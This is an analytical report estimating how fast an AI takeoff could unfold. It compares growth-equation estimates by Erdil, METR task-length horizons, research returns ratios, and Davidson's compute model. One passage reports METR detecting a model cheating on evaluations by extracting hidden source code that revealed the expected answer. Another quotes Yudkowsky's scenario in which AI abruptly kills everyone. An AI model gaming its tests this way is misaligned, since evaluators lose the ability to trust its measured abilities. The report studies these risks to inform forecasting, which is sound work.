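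Past revenue also pays for investment, as in the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, so we can't tell from a rise in both how much of next year's revenue any particular dollar of investment produced. If half of the $10 billion gain in 2022 came from new customers for older products, the investment of 2021 produced only the other half, and r falls to 1.6. But a data centre or a research result can bring in money for years, so counting only the first year's gain makes r too low.

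To measure the return properly, we would have to know what would have happened with less investment. The change in revenue alone can be misleading. From 2014 to 2017, American mobile carriers invested $116 billion, and their yearly revenue ended up $10 billion lower than in 2013, so the formula gives a negative return. But they were probably not wasting their money, since data traffic quadrupled between 2014 and 2017 and a carrier that had stopped building would have lost customers to its rivals.

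### What a rough estimate can still rule out

The best argument for borrowing B is that the feedback it describes is very general. If AI systems could make more of everything they needed, including chips, power stations and AI systems, their output would grow at least exponentially. Any extra discoveries would then push B above zero, as in Roodman's worked example. This makes a positive B plausible for AI that can replace people throughout the economy, though it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right value. The argument is much weaker for AI that still needs people.

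Erdil also has a good reply to some worries about bottlenecks. A reader brought up Amdahl's law, which says that the steps a program must carry out one after another limit how much it gains from extra processors. Erdil agreed that the law applied, but answered that his r came from the actual performance of the AI industry, and that a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude suggested such obstacles were already slowing AI down. This reply works for obstacles that existed in 2022, but not for those that appear only when AI is a thousand times larger.

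His estimate is most useful for ruling out the very fastest takeoffs, because that doesn't require much precision. If AI starts at the size of the world economy and reinvests everything, the blow-up time in years is 1/(B·r). At B = 0.5, an explosion within a day would need an r of about 730, or 230 times Erdil's figure. Even with B = 1, the highest value he thinks history allows, his figures give an r of 100 and a blow-up time of 3.7 days. In the extreme case where all AI prices fall tenfold in a year, r is 170 and the blow-up time is about four days at B = 0.5.

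Treating AI as a young industry strengthens this limit, because help from the rest of the economy inflates r. Lower reinvestment also slows the explosion. The limit could still fail if AGI improved itself in a way that today's spending and revenue don't reflect at all, and people who expect a takeoff within hours usually have something like that in mind. For them, the relevant evidence is how quickly AI systems gain ability, regardless of spending.

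## Do other measures of AI progress show the same gap?

The world economy's most recent doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The length of software task that the best AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster in recent years. Dividing the economy's doubling time by AI's puts AI progress at 35 to 78 times the speed of economic growth. Erdil's method gives a gap of about 60 for revenue, which is within that range.

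Doubling times are a separate check on whether AI is improving unusually fast, because they require neither revenue figures nor a borrowed exponent. But their agreement with Erdil's result doesn't confirm it. His speed gap compares two growth rates at the same size, while a ratio of doubling times compares them as they are today. Task length and the world economy can't be matched by size because they are measured in different units.

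The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) gives three doubling times, each for a trend with a different start date. The table's last row is a newer figure, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to the news site The Information. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Trend in task length | Doubling time | Ratio to GWP's 19 years |
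|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 35 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 53 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 78 |
| METR's November 2026 update, as reported | 3.6 months | 63 |

GWP took only 14 years to double between 1950 and 1973. Using that period lowers every ratio by about a quarter.

### How METR measures task length

METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In January 2026 it was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

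The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

Recent models have reached the limit of what these tasks can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

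Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks, and according to Faisal's report, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

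The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as its ceiling. When METR revised its task collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. That change alone raises the ratio of horizon growth to GWP growth from 64 to 78.

It is hard to tell whether METR's time horizon is growing hyperbolically. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which corresponds to a scale exponent B of about zero. The shorter doubling times since then suggest acceleration, but some of the change comes from the new tasks.

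### Longer tasks and more output

Doubling GWP means doubling the world's output, but doubling a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, could raise its output by much more or much less than a factor of two. A programmer who moves from one-hour to two-hour assignments doesn't necessarily produce twice as much software. But if a job takes two hours, a model that can do only the first hour may be almost useless, while one that can do all of it may replace a worker.

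If output is proportional to the horizon raised to some power k, output's exponential growth rate is k times the horizon's, so its ratio to GWP's growth rate is also multiplied by k. If k is one quarter, the ratio of 78 falls to 20, and if k is two, it rises to 157. None of the horizon measurements gives a value for k.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a program can check the answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly between domains.

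OpenAI's agents complete 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn, still far below a working week. This calculation is new and very rough, but it implies a doubling time of around five months, which is within METR's range.

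OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success and finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. So AI may be improving quickly at real research, but how quickly depends on how reliable we need it to be.

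Work that requires judgment is even harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A model with a one-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers can't necessarily do a week's work in every kind of research.

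### Points on an index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

We can't divide these figures by GWP growth because the index, like temperature in Celsius, has no natural zero. If the best score rises from 150 to 164 in a year, it grows 9%. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the differences between models would be the same, but the best score would rise from 50 to 64, or 28%. GWP grew 3.7% a year, so AI progress would seem 2.5 times faster on the first scale and 7.6 times faster on the second.

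The index can still show whether AI progress is speeding up, since moving the zero doesn't change the number of points gained. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Treating this as faster progress assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at any score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

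Comparing the index with GWP requires converting its points into a quantity with a true zero. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises research productivity by 9%. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double research productivity every 6.9 months, which is 33 times as fast as GWP grows. If each point raised productivity by 15%, the ratio would be 54, so the result depends on the conversion as much as on the index.

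### Efficiency and productivity

Algorithmic efficiency has a true zero, and it doubles when the same performance takes half as much computation. The nearest equivalent for the whole economy is total factor productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a productivity growth rate of 1.25% a year, at which productivity doubles in 56 years.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates for AI and other software. The ratios in the last column are new calculations.

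| What became more efficient | Doubling time | Ratio to productivity's 56 years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in general, median over several decades | 2.8 years | 20 |
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 42 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 84 (48 to 134) |
| Cost of running language models, since late 2021 | 3.6 months | 190 |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days | 800 |

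The Dota estimate is rough and covers a short period. The two language-model estimates differ partly because the cost of running a model also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. The training estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting. Eth and Davidson estimate that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, which gives a ratio of 112, but their figures go only to early 2025.

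The row for algorithms in general is a useful check because it covers software unrelated to AI. Its ratio of 20 shows how misleading it is to compare one kind of software with an average for the whole economy, which includes haircuts and house building. Language models improved in efficiency about four times as fast as the median algorithm, but even that comparison is uncertain, because nearly half the algorithm families barely improved and about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

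### Is AI labour growing 500 times faster than human labour?

A much larger number appears in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. They claim that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Their calculation combines the falling cost of running AI with the growing supply of computers:

- In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words). By the time they wrote, a better model cost about $0.04. They treat this as a tenfold gain in efficiency each year.
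- The computing available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together with the efficiency gain, this would allow 25 times as many copies of a model to run each year.
- Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.
- A 25-fold rise is a gain of 2,400%. Dividing this by 4% gives 600, which the main text gives as "more than 500x".

The division is correct, but its result depends on using a year as the period. The next table uses the same two growth rates over other periods.

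| Period | Growth in AI labour | Growth in human research effort | Ratio of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.89% | 0.011% | 82 |
| Month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 |
| Year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| Decade | 9.5 million billion % | 48% | 200 trillion |

Compounding causes the difference. Most of AI's percentage gain over a year is growth on top of earlier growth, while for human research effort, which grows 4% a year, this effect is tiny. Logarithmic growth rates remove the effect, so their ratio is the same whatever period we choose. The natural logarithm of 25 is 3.22 and that of 1.04 is 0.039, so AI labour grows 82 times faster than human research effort. The doubling times, 79 days for AI labour and 17.7 years for human research effort, have the same ratio.

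The correction undermines MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress became 100 times slower. If AI labour took 100 times as long to double, it would double every 21.5 years, more slowly than human research effort does now. Combined research labour would then grow slightly more slowly than before, even after AI had matched the human contribution. The conclusion seems right in percentages because a hundredth of 2,400% is 24%.

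Their broader argument still holds. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. Using logarithmic rates, that is 41 times the growth rate of human research effort, rather than the 100 times they give, but it is still an enormous change.

The 25-fold figure is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold efficiency gain by saying that a doubling of effective training compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, roughly halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they reason that for language models, effective training compute must grow fourfold to halve the running cost. If it grows tenfold a year, efficiency would then improve only 3.2-fold (√10). Multiplying by 2.5 gives 7.9-fold growth in AI labour and a ratio of 53. In the same footnote, they cite a board-game experiment in which ten times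 the training cut the running cost by a factor of 15, which would put the ratio at 92.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate because developers can also make the models smarter. But they count copies of a model as labour, and extra copies help little with work that none of them can do, such as producing the useful evaluations that METR tried and failed to get from AI. The claim is therefore strongest for a future in which AI has already matched human researchers, which is the case they mainly apply it to.

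### Does faster research lead to even faster research?

We can't tell from a high growth rate today whether progress would accelerate once AI did the research. Eth and Davidson address this question using the research returns ratio, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio has no units of time or money.

They explain it with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling its efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1, and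 infinitely many doublings take eight months in total.

The research returns ratio is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The threshold is 1, where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the one before.

A standard model of research gives the same condition. With A for efficiency and S for research effort, it is

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·S^λ

Here θ sets the speed, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing by A gives efficiency's growth rate, θ·S^λ/A^β.

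While people do the research, efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if S^λ and A^β grow equally fast. This requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

So efficiency doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles just as often, so λ/β is also the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative effort, which is the research returns ratio. We can therefore estimate λ/β from past human research.

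Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so S equals c·A for some constant c. Substituting this into the model gives

dA/dt = θ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with B = λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

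### Estimates for software and the economy

Epoch has estimated the ratio for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central values. For the wider economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper gives the estimates by Bloom and colleagues that Roodman also used. In these estimates, β is 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The values of B are new calculations and use λ = 1 except in the last row.

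| Field | Research returns ratio | Implied B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 0.29 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Wider economy, λ = 1 | 0.32 | −2.1 |
| Wider economy, λ = 0.75 | 0.31 | −1.65 |

Epoch's estimate for image recognition is the most relevant of its software estimates to modern AI, and its range extends from below 1 to above it. Eth and Davidson add that preliminary work at Epoch suggests the ratio for language models is at least as high as for image recognition. They also cite a much rougher figure of 4 for algorithms in general, found by dividing 28% annual efficiency growth by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. The figure is 3.6 if logarithmic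 growth rates are used.

In the wider economy, a doubling of research effort has produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity, so progress would slow if research effort depended on technology alone. Growth in Roodman's model can still accelerate because research funding rises with total output.

These estimates also help explain why AI has improved faster than the economy. Epoch found that image recognition doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, 74 times as fast as productivity. With a returns ratio of 1.4, cumulative research effort must have doubled about every 13 months. Research effort in the wider economy takes nearly 18 years to double, so effort grew about 17 times as fast in image recognition. Better returns account for the remaining factor of 4.4. On this new calculation, most of the gap came from faster growth in research effort, which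 human researchers can't sustain for long. AI systems doing the research might be able to, if their numbers grew with efficiency.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the ratio for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than Epoch's figure for image recognition because they also count improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked, each of which they think might double the ratio. They lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of computers, because researchers made past discoveries while computing power was growing quickly and may have needed the extra power for experiments. With fixed hardware, researchers would also lose the easy discoveries that become available at each new scale.

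One reply to this concern is that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Another is that researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson think accelerating progress is reasonably likely but not certain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance at roughly even. Since the adjustments in both directions are guesses, the evidence doesn't support much more confidence than that.

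When λ = 1, the range from 0.5 to 2 corresponds to a B between −1 and 0.5. Erdil's borrowed value of 0.5 is at the optimistic end of that B range, though his exponent also reflects spending on chips.

### Acceleration without a speed

The research returns ratio does not include the constant θ, so two systems with the same ratio can improve at very different speeds. In the example where progress accelerates, infinitely many doublings take eight months. If each AI researcher wrote one paper a year instead of one a month, the doublings would take eight years, and the ratio would still be 1.7.

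To estimate the speed of progress, Eth and Davidson have to guess separately that full automation of AI research would shorten software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time starts at one month and the ratio is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If the ratio is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows down, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient within the first year. If the ratio is 3 but the first doubling takes two years, software would not have doubled by the end of that first year.

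## How fast would takeoff be if AI were ten or a hundred times faster?

In the growth equation, the rate constant r appears only as a multiplier of time. If AI and civilisation have the same B and start at the same size, AI that is c times faster therefore achieves the same growth in 1/c of the time. The table uses a B of 0.5 and a human rate of 0.05. It assumes that AI starts with the output of the whole world economy and reinvests all of it.

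| Speed gap | Blow-up time | First doubling of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 11.7 years |
| 10 | 4 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | 8 months | about 70 days |
| 100 | about 5 months | 43 days |

The economy's last doubling took 19 years, longer than the 11.7 years implied by the fitted curve. If AI fell short of its own curve by the same proportion, the first doubling at a gap of 60 would take nearly four months.

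The row for 60 is Erdil's result. In his Metaculus essay, he imagined AGI arriving in 2022 with no transition and the world immediately spending all its output on improving it. The explosion still took eight months, which he considered "moderately strong evidence" against a takeoff of about one month, provided AGI comes soon. To get one month from the same start, r would have to be eight times higher, which has about a 3% chance given the uncertainty Erdil assigns to r. He adds the condition about timing because an economy 64 times larger would also shorten the takeoff to one month.

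### Why a later AGI would take off faster

If growth is hyperbolic, AGI takes off faster when it arrives in a richer world, because it has more resources to draw on. At B = 0.5, starting with four times the output halves the blow-up time.

Erdil simulated this by drawing each quantity from a probability distribution. The last column below gives the range within one standard deviation of the median, which contains about two thirds of the draws.

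| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| r | 3 | 1 to 9 |
| GWP when AGI arrives (2022 = 1) | 90 | 7 to 1,100 |
| Share of GWP spent on improving AI | 6.7% | 2.2% to 20% |

A quarter of the simulated takeoffs took less than about a month, half took less than three months, and three quarters took less than a year. When Erdil replaced his own distribution for GWP with one based on the Metaculus community's expected dates for AGI, the three figures rose to four months, one year and three years.

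These results depend heavily on the median GWP. At 3% growth, the world economy would need about 150 years to become 90 times larger, so Erdil's shortest takeoffs mostly belong to a distant future. In a new calculation that keeps his other distributions but has AGI arrive in an economy of 2022's size, the median takeoff lasts about 2.6 years, and the middle half of the results runs from 1.1 to 5.9 years. This is the relevant calculation for anyone who expects AGI soon.

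Recent history also gives some reason to doubt the size effect. World output has grown more than fourfold since 1973, which at B = 0.5 should have more than doubled its growth rate. Instead, growth fell from 4.8% a year in the period before 1973 to 3.7% after 2000. If AI's growth responded to size that weakly, takeoff would not be shorter if it started in a richer world.

### How much would people reinvest?

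The effective rate r·q^(1+B) accounts for the output that people consume instead of reinvesting. The next table holds the reinvestment share q constant throughout takeoff and gives new calculations of the blow-up time, with the first doubling of output in brackets.

| Speed gap | All output reinvested | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 years (1.2 years) | 11 years (3.3 years) | 32 years (9.4 years) | 126 years (37 years) |
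| 60 | 8 months (70 days) | 1.9 years (6.6 months) | 5.3 years (1.6 years) | 21 years (6.2 years) |
| 100 | 5 months (43 days) | 1.1 years (4 months) | 3.2 years (11 months) | 13 years (3.7 years) |

If AI reinvested a tenth of its output instead of all of it, takeoff would be about 32 times slower. This slowdown applies only to AI, because the human rate constant already allows for consumption. With a gap of 10, AI would therefore take about three times as long as civilisation's 40 years.

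Erdil's q changes only the starting point, so if q is one tenth, his version takes 2.1 years instead of 21. The economy would double several times without people getting any more of its output.

Assuming that the share of output reinvested stays constant is also a strong assumption, since a much richer world could afford to reinvest more. If the share started at a tenth and rose as output grew, takeoff would last between 2 and 21 years. The owners of AI companies might prefer a takeoff closer to 2 years, but voters and governments would also influence its speed.

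### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling, and so on. This definition relies on doublings we could observe instead of the infinity.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins. This is a sensible reading, because if the two overlapped, the same growth could count towards both.

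A smooth hyperbola with B = 0.5 passes easily, since each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. A sudden switch from the human curve to AI's can fail. Suppose the economy is growing at 3.7% a year when AGI arrives and makes it follow a curve with a speed gap of 10:

- Output first doubles within a single year in the interval that starts seven months after the switch.
- In those seven months, output has risen 37%.
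- In the preceding three years and five months, it rose 13%.
- Over the complete four years, output has therefore grown about 55%, which is well short of doubling.

This takeoff counts as fast even though it lasts four years. With a gap of 60, the outcome depends on reinvestment. The calculations below are new and assume the same sudden switch.

| Share reinvested | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling? | Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling? |
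|---|---|---|
| All | No | No |
| Half | No | No |
| A quarter | Yes | No |
| A tenth | Yes | Yes |

A 60-fold gap isn't enough to tell whether takeoff would be fast, even if AGI arrives overnight, because the two versions of the test give different results when a quarter is reinvested.

### Has the world economy ever failed it?

AI Impacts applied the test to historical estimates of GWP and found two apparent failures. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, although it had apparently never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. The second case coincides with the beginning of farming.

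In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson divides each doubling time in Roodman's data on gross world product by the next one. He treats ratios of 4 or more as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 were each 2 to 2.7 times as fast as the one before, and none of the five since 1913 was twice as fast as the one before.

Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 during the transition to AI, which corresponds to B = 1 in the growth equation. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

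If the two failures in twelve thousand years really happened, they show that a fast takeoff is possible. Both fall in the oldest and least reliable part of the record, so they deserve little weight. There is much better evidence that industrial growth built up over several doublings.

### Could AI transform the world without showing up in GWP first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of sudden takeoff, thinks economic growth may not speed up before it happens. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he expects growth of about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everybody. If AI then consumed the solar system within days, that would count as the first one-year doubling of output, with no four-year doubling before it.

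Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much impact AI systems that are almost as good as AGI would have. Christiano argues that such a system should come before AGI and have nearly as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky replies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. His main example is chimpanzees, which have brains similar to ours but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

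Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make each AI system useful. Yudkowsky doesn't think this removes the problem, because a fairly small change to an ape brain still produced the ability to make everything from stone axes to nuclear reactors. AI researchers could find a similar change before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

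Christiano's point seems stronger for software that companies can sell at every stage of its development. But it shows only that weaker systems would be useful. To double world output, they would also need several years of widespread use. An AI sector can grow smoothly and still be too small to notice in GWP until shortly before it dominates the economy.

### Adding AI output to human output

The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* makes that last argument. A reply, evidently by Christiano, turns it into a simple calculation. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is human output plus AI output. In the calculation, human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year.

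When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, so this is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01. The total grew 1.98-fold in those four years, so even 1% annual growth in human output would complete a four-year doubling. Annual tripling of AI output is therefore almost exactly the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff.

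The other rows follow from the same calculation, with constant human output.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Total growth over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.1-fold |

Current AI revenue growth is above or below the threshold, depending on the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue looks set to be nearly five times as high in 2026 as in 2025, while Gartner expects sales of all AI software to rise 60%. But the two companies' revenue is still under $100 billion. If it tripled every year, it would take six to seven years to reach the size of the world economy, and the result of the test depends on how fast it is growing at the end of that period.

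The participant who replied raises the probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability close to the line between fast and slow. This participant expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would increase output earlier and make takeoff slower. Another participant thinks this effect is too small to matter, because the steps that people still have to do would hold up the rest. He says he would consider a slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind about that.

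### Erdil's model of gradual automation

Erdil's eight months also assume that AI goes from helping with none of its own development to doing all of it. He relaxes this with a third equation:

dx/dt = r·(f+x)^(ρ(1+B))·f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

As before, x is AI output and f is human effort. The new parameter ρ is the share of the work of improving AI that either people or AI can do. Only people can do the remaining share, 1−ρ. If ρ is 0, the equation reduces to r·f^(1+B), in which only human effort counts. If ρ is 1, it becomes r·(f+x)^(1+B), which is Erdil's equation for a world with AGI.

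The table shows how the growth of AI output depends on ρ, assuming human effort is 1% of GWP, AI output is 10% of GWP, r is 3, and B is 0.5. These are new calculations.

| ρ | Gain in AI output over a year, as a share of GWP | Growth rate of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 0.67 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 53% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 109% |

Growth rises 36-fold from the first row to the last, but much of the increase comes before AI can do everything. Gradual automation can therefore give a few years of unusually fast growth before AGI.

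Whether growth then feeds on itself depends on the power to which the equation raises AI's contribution. If human effort stays fixed and x is large, dx/dt is roughly proportional to x^(ρ(1+B)). The growth rate rises with size only if this exponent exceeds 1, which means

ρ > 1/(1+B)

At B = 0.5, the threshold for ρ is two thirds. If ρ is 0.5, doubling a large AI sector makes its yearly gain 1.7 times as large, so its percentage growth falls. If ρ is 0.8, the gain becomes 2.3 times as large and percentage growth rises. A lower B raises the threshold, and at B = 0 even complete automation gives only exponential growth.

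The threshold applies only if human effort can't keep up with AI output. If f grew in proportion to x, the two exponents would add up to 1+B, and growth would be hyperbolic at any value of ρ. It is implausible that f would grow this way if it means the number of researchers, since people take decades to raise and train. It is more plausible if f means money, because AI companies already spend their revenue on chips and salaries.

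Erdil had too little data to estimate how quickly ρ would rise, so he tried various schedules based on different dates for AGI. Under a wide range of them, AGI gave a year or two of warning of the singularity, and the economy typically grew 30% to 70% in the year before it. Takeoff was slow by Christiano's test in some simulations and fast in others. Erdil was 95% confident that AGI would noticeably affect growth some years before the singularity. He gave a 75% chance that an eight-year doubling of GWP would come before a two-year one, and a 50% chance that a four-year doubling would come before a one-year one.

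The difference between the last two surprised him. It probably arises because ρ(1+B) is near or below 1 in the early years, which leaves time for an eight-year doubling, while the sharpest acceleration comes near the end.

The 95% probability seems too high. It leaves only 5% for Yudkowsky's scenario, long delays in adopting AI, and the possibility that the growth equation is wrong. Erdil himself says he arguably ignored the most interesting question, which is how to estimate the period of partial automation.

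### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, focuses on that period. It estimates how long it would take to go from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The model doesn't use Erdil's speed gap, so it provides a separate estimate.

The model assumes that AI ability depends on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thinks anything from ten times to a hundred million times is plausible. He then estimates how fast developers would achieve that increase through higher spending, better chips and better software.

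| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rising investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Rising investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Adding AI's help with research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

Automating some tasks can raise output a lot because people can move to the tasks that remain. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half, which doubles output. Output rises further if AI does far more of the automated tasks than people used to, up to a total of eight times the original level, according to Davidson. The same reasoning applies to research, so each advance speeds up the next.

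In the middle 80% of simulations, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate is also three years, but with a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years. He allows for delays that the model leaves out and for a sudden jump in ability, which he gives about a 6% chance.

The model also produces growth rates for the world economy:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of GWP |
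|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

A doubling time of 0.7 years means growth of about 170% a year, well above the 30% to 70% in Erdil's simulations. Davidson warns that his growth rates are probably too high because the model assumes that companies adopt new AI without delay. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website for exploring the model. The website's *Monte Carlo analysis* classifies 74% of the simulations as slow takeoffs. The median time for annual GWP growth to rise from 5% to 20% is 2.4 years.

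Davidson times the approach to full automation and Erdil times what happens afterwards, so they seem to disagree about whether an early AGI would take off faster. When Davidson lowers the median computation needed for AGI by a factor of 100,000, full automation comes about ten years sooner and takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI is easy to build, the distance from 20% to 100% automation can't be very large, and developers can cover much of it by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run. An early AGI could arrive after this shorter approach and then take longer to transform a smaller economy.

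Some of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. The investment boom in his simulations begins around 2036 in the median case, but Gartner forecasts $1.4 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026. If developers use up the easy increases in spending before AI can automate 20% of tasks, they will have less room to raise spending quickly during takeoff. His software assumption, however, errs toward a slower takeoff. He assumed that algorithms for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, while recent estimates of the doubling time for language models are eight months or less.

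### If software alone drives takeoff

Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. His main reason is that AGI systems would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold. He thinks the first doubling of software efficiency would then take a month or less, and gives about a 65% chance that progress would keep accelerating for a time even with no new chips.

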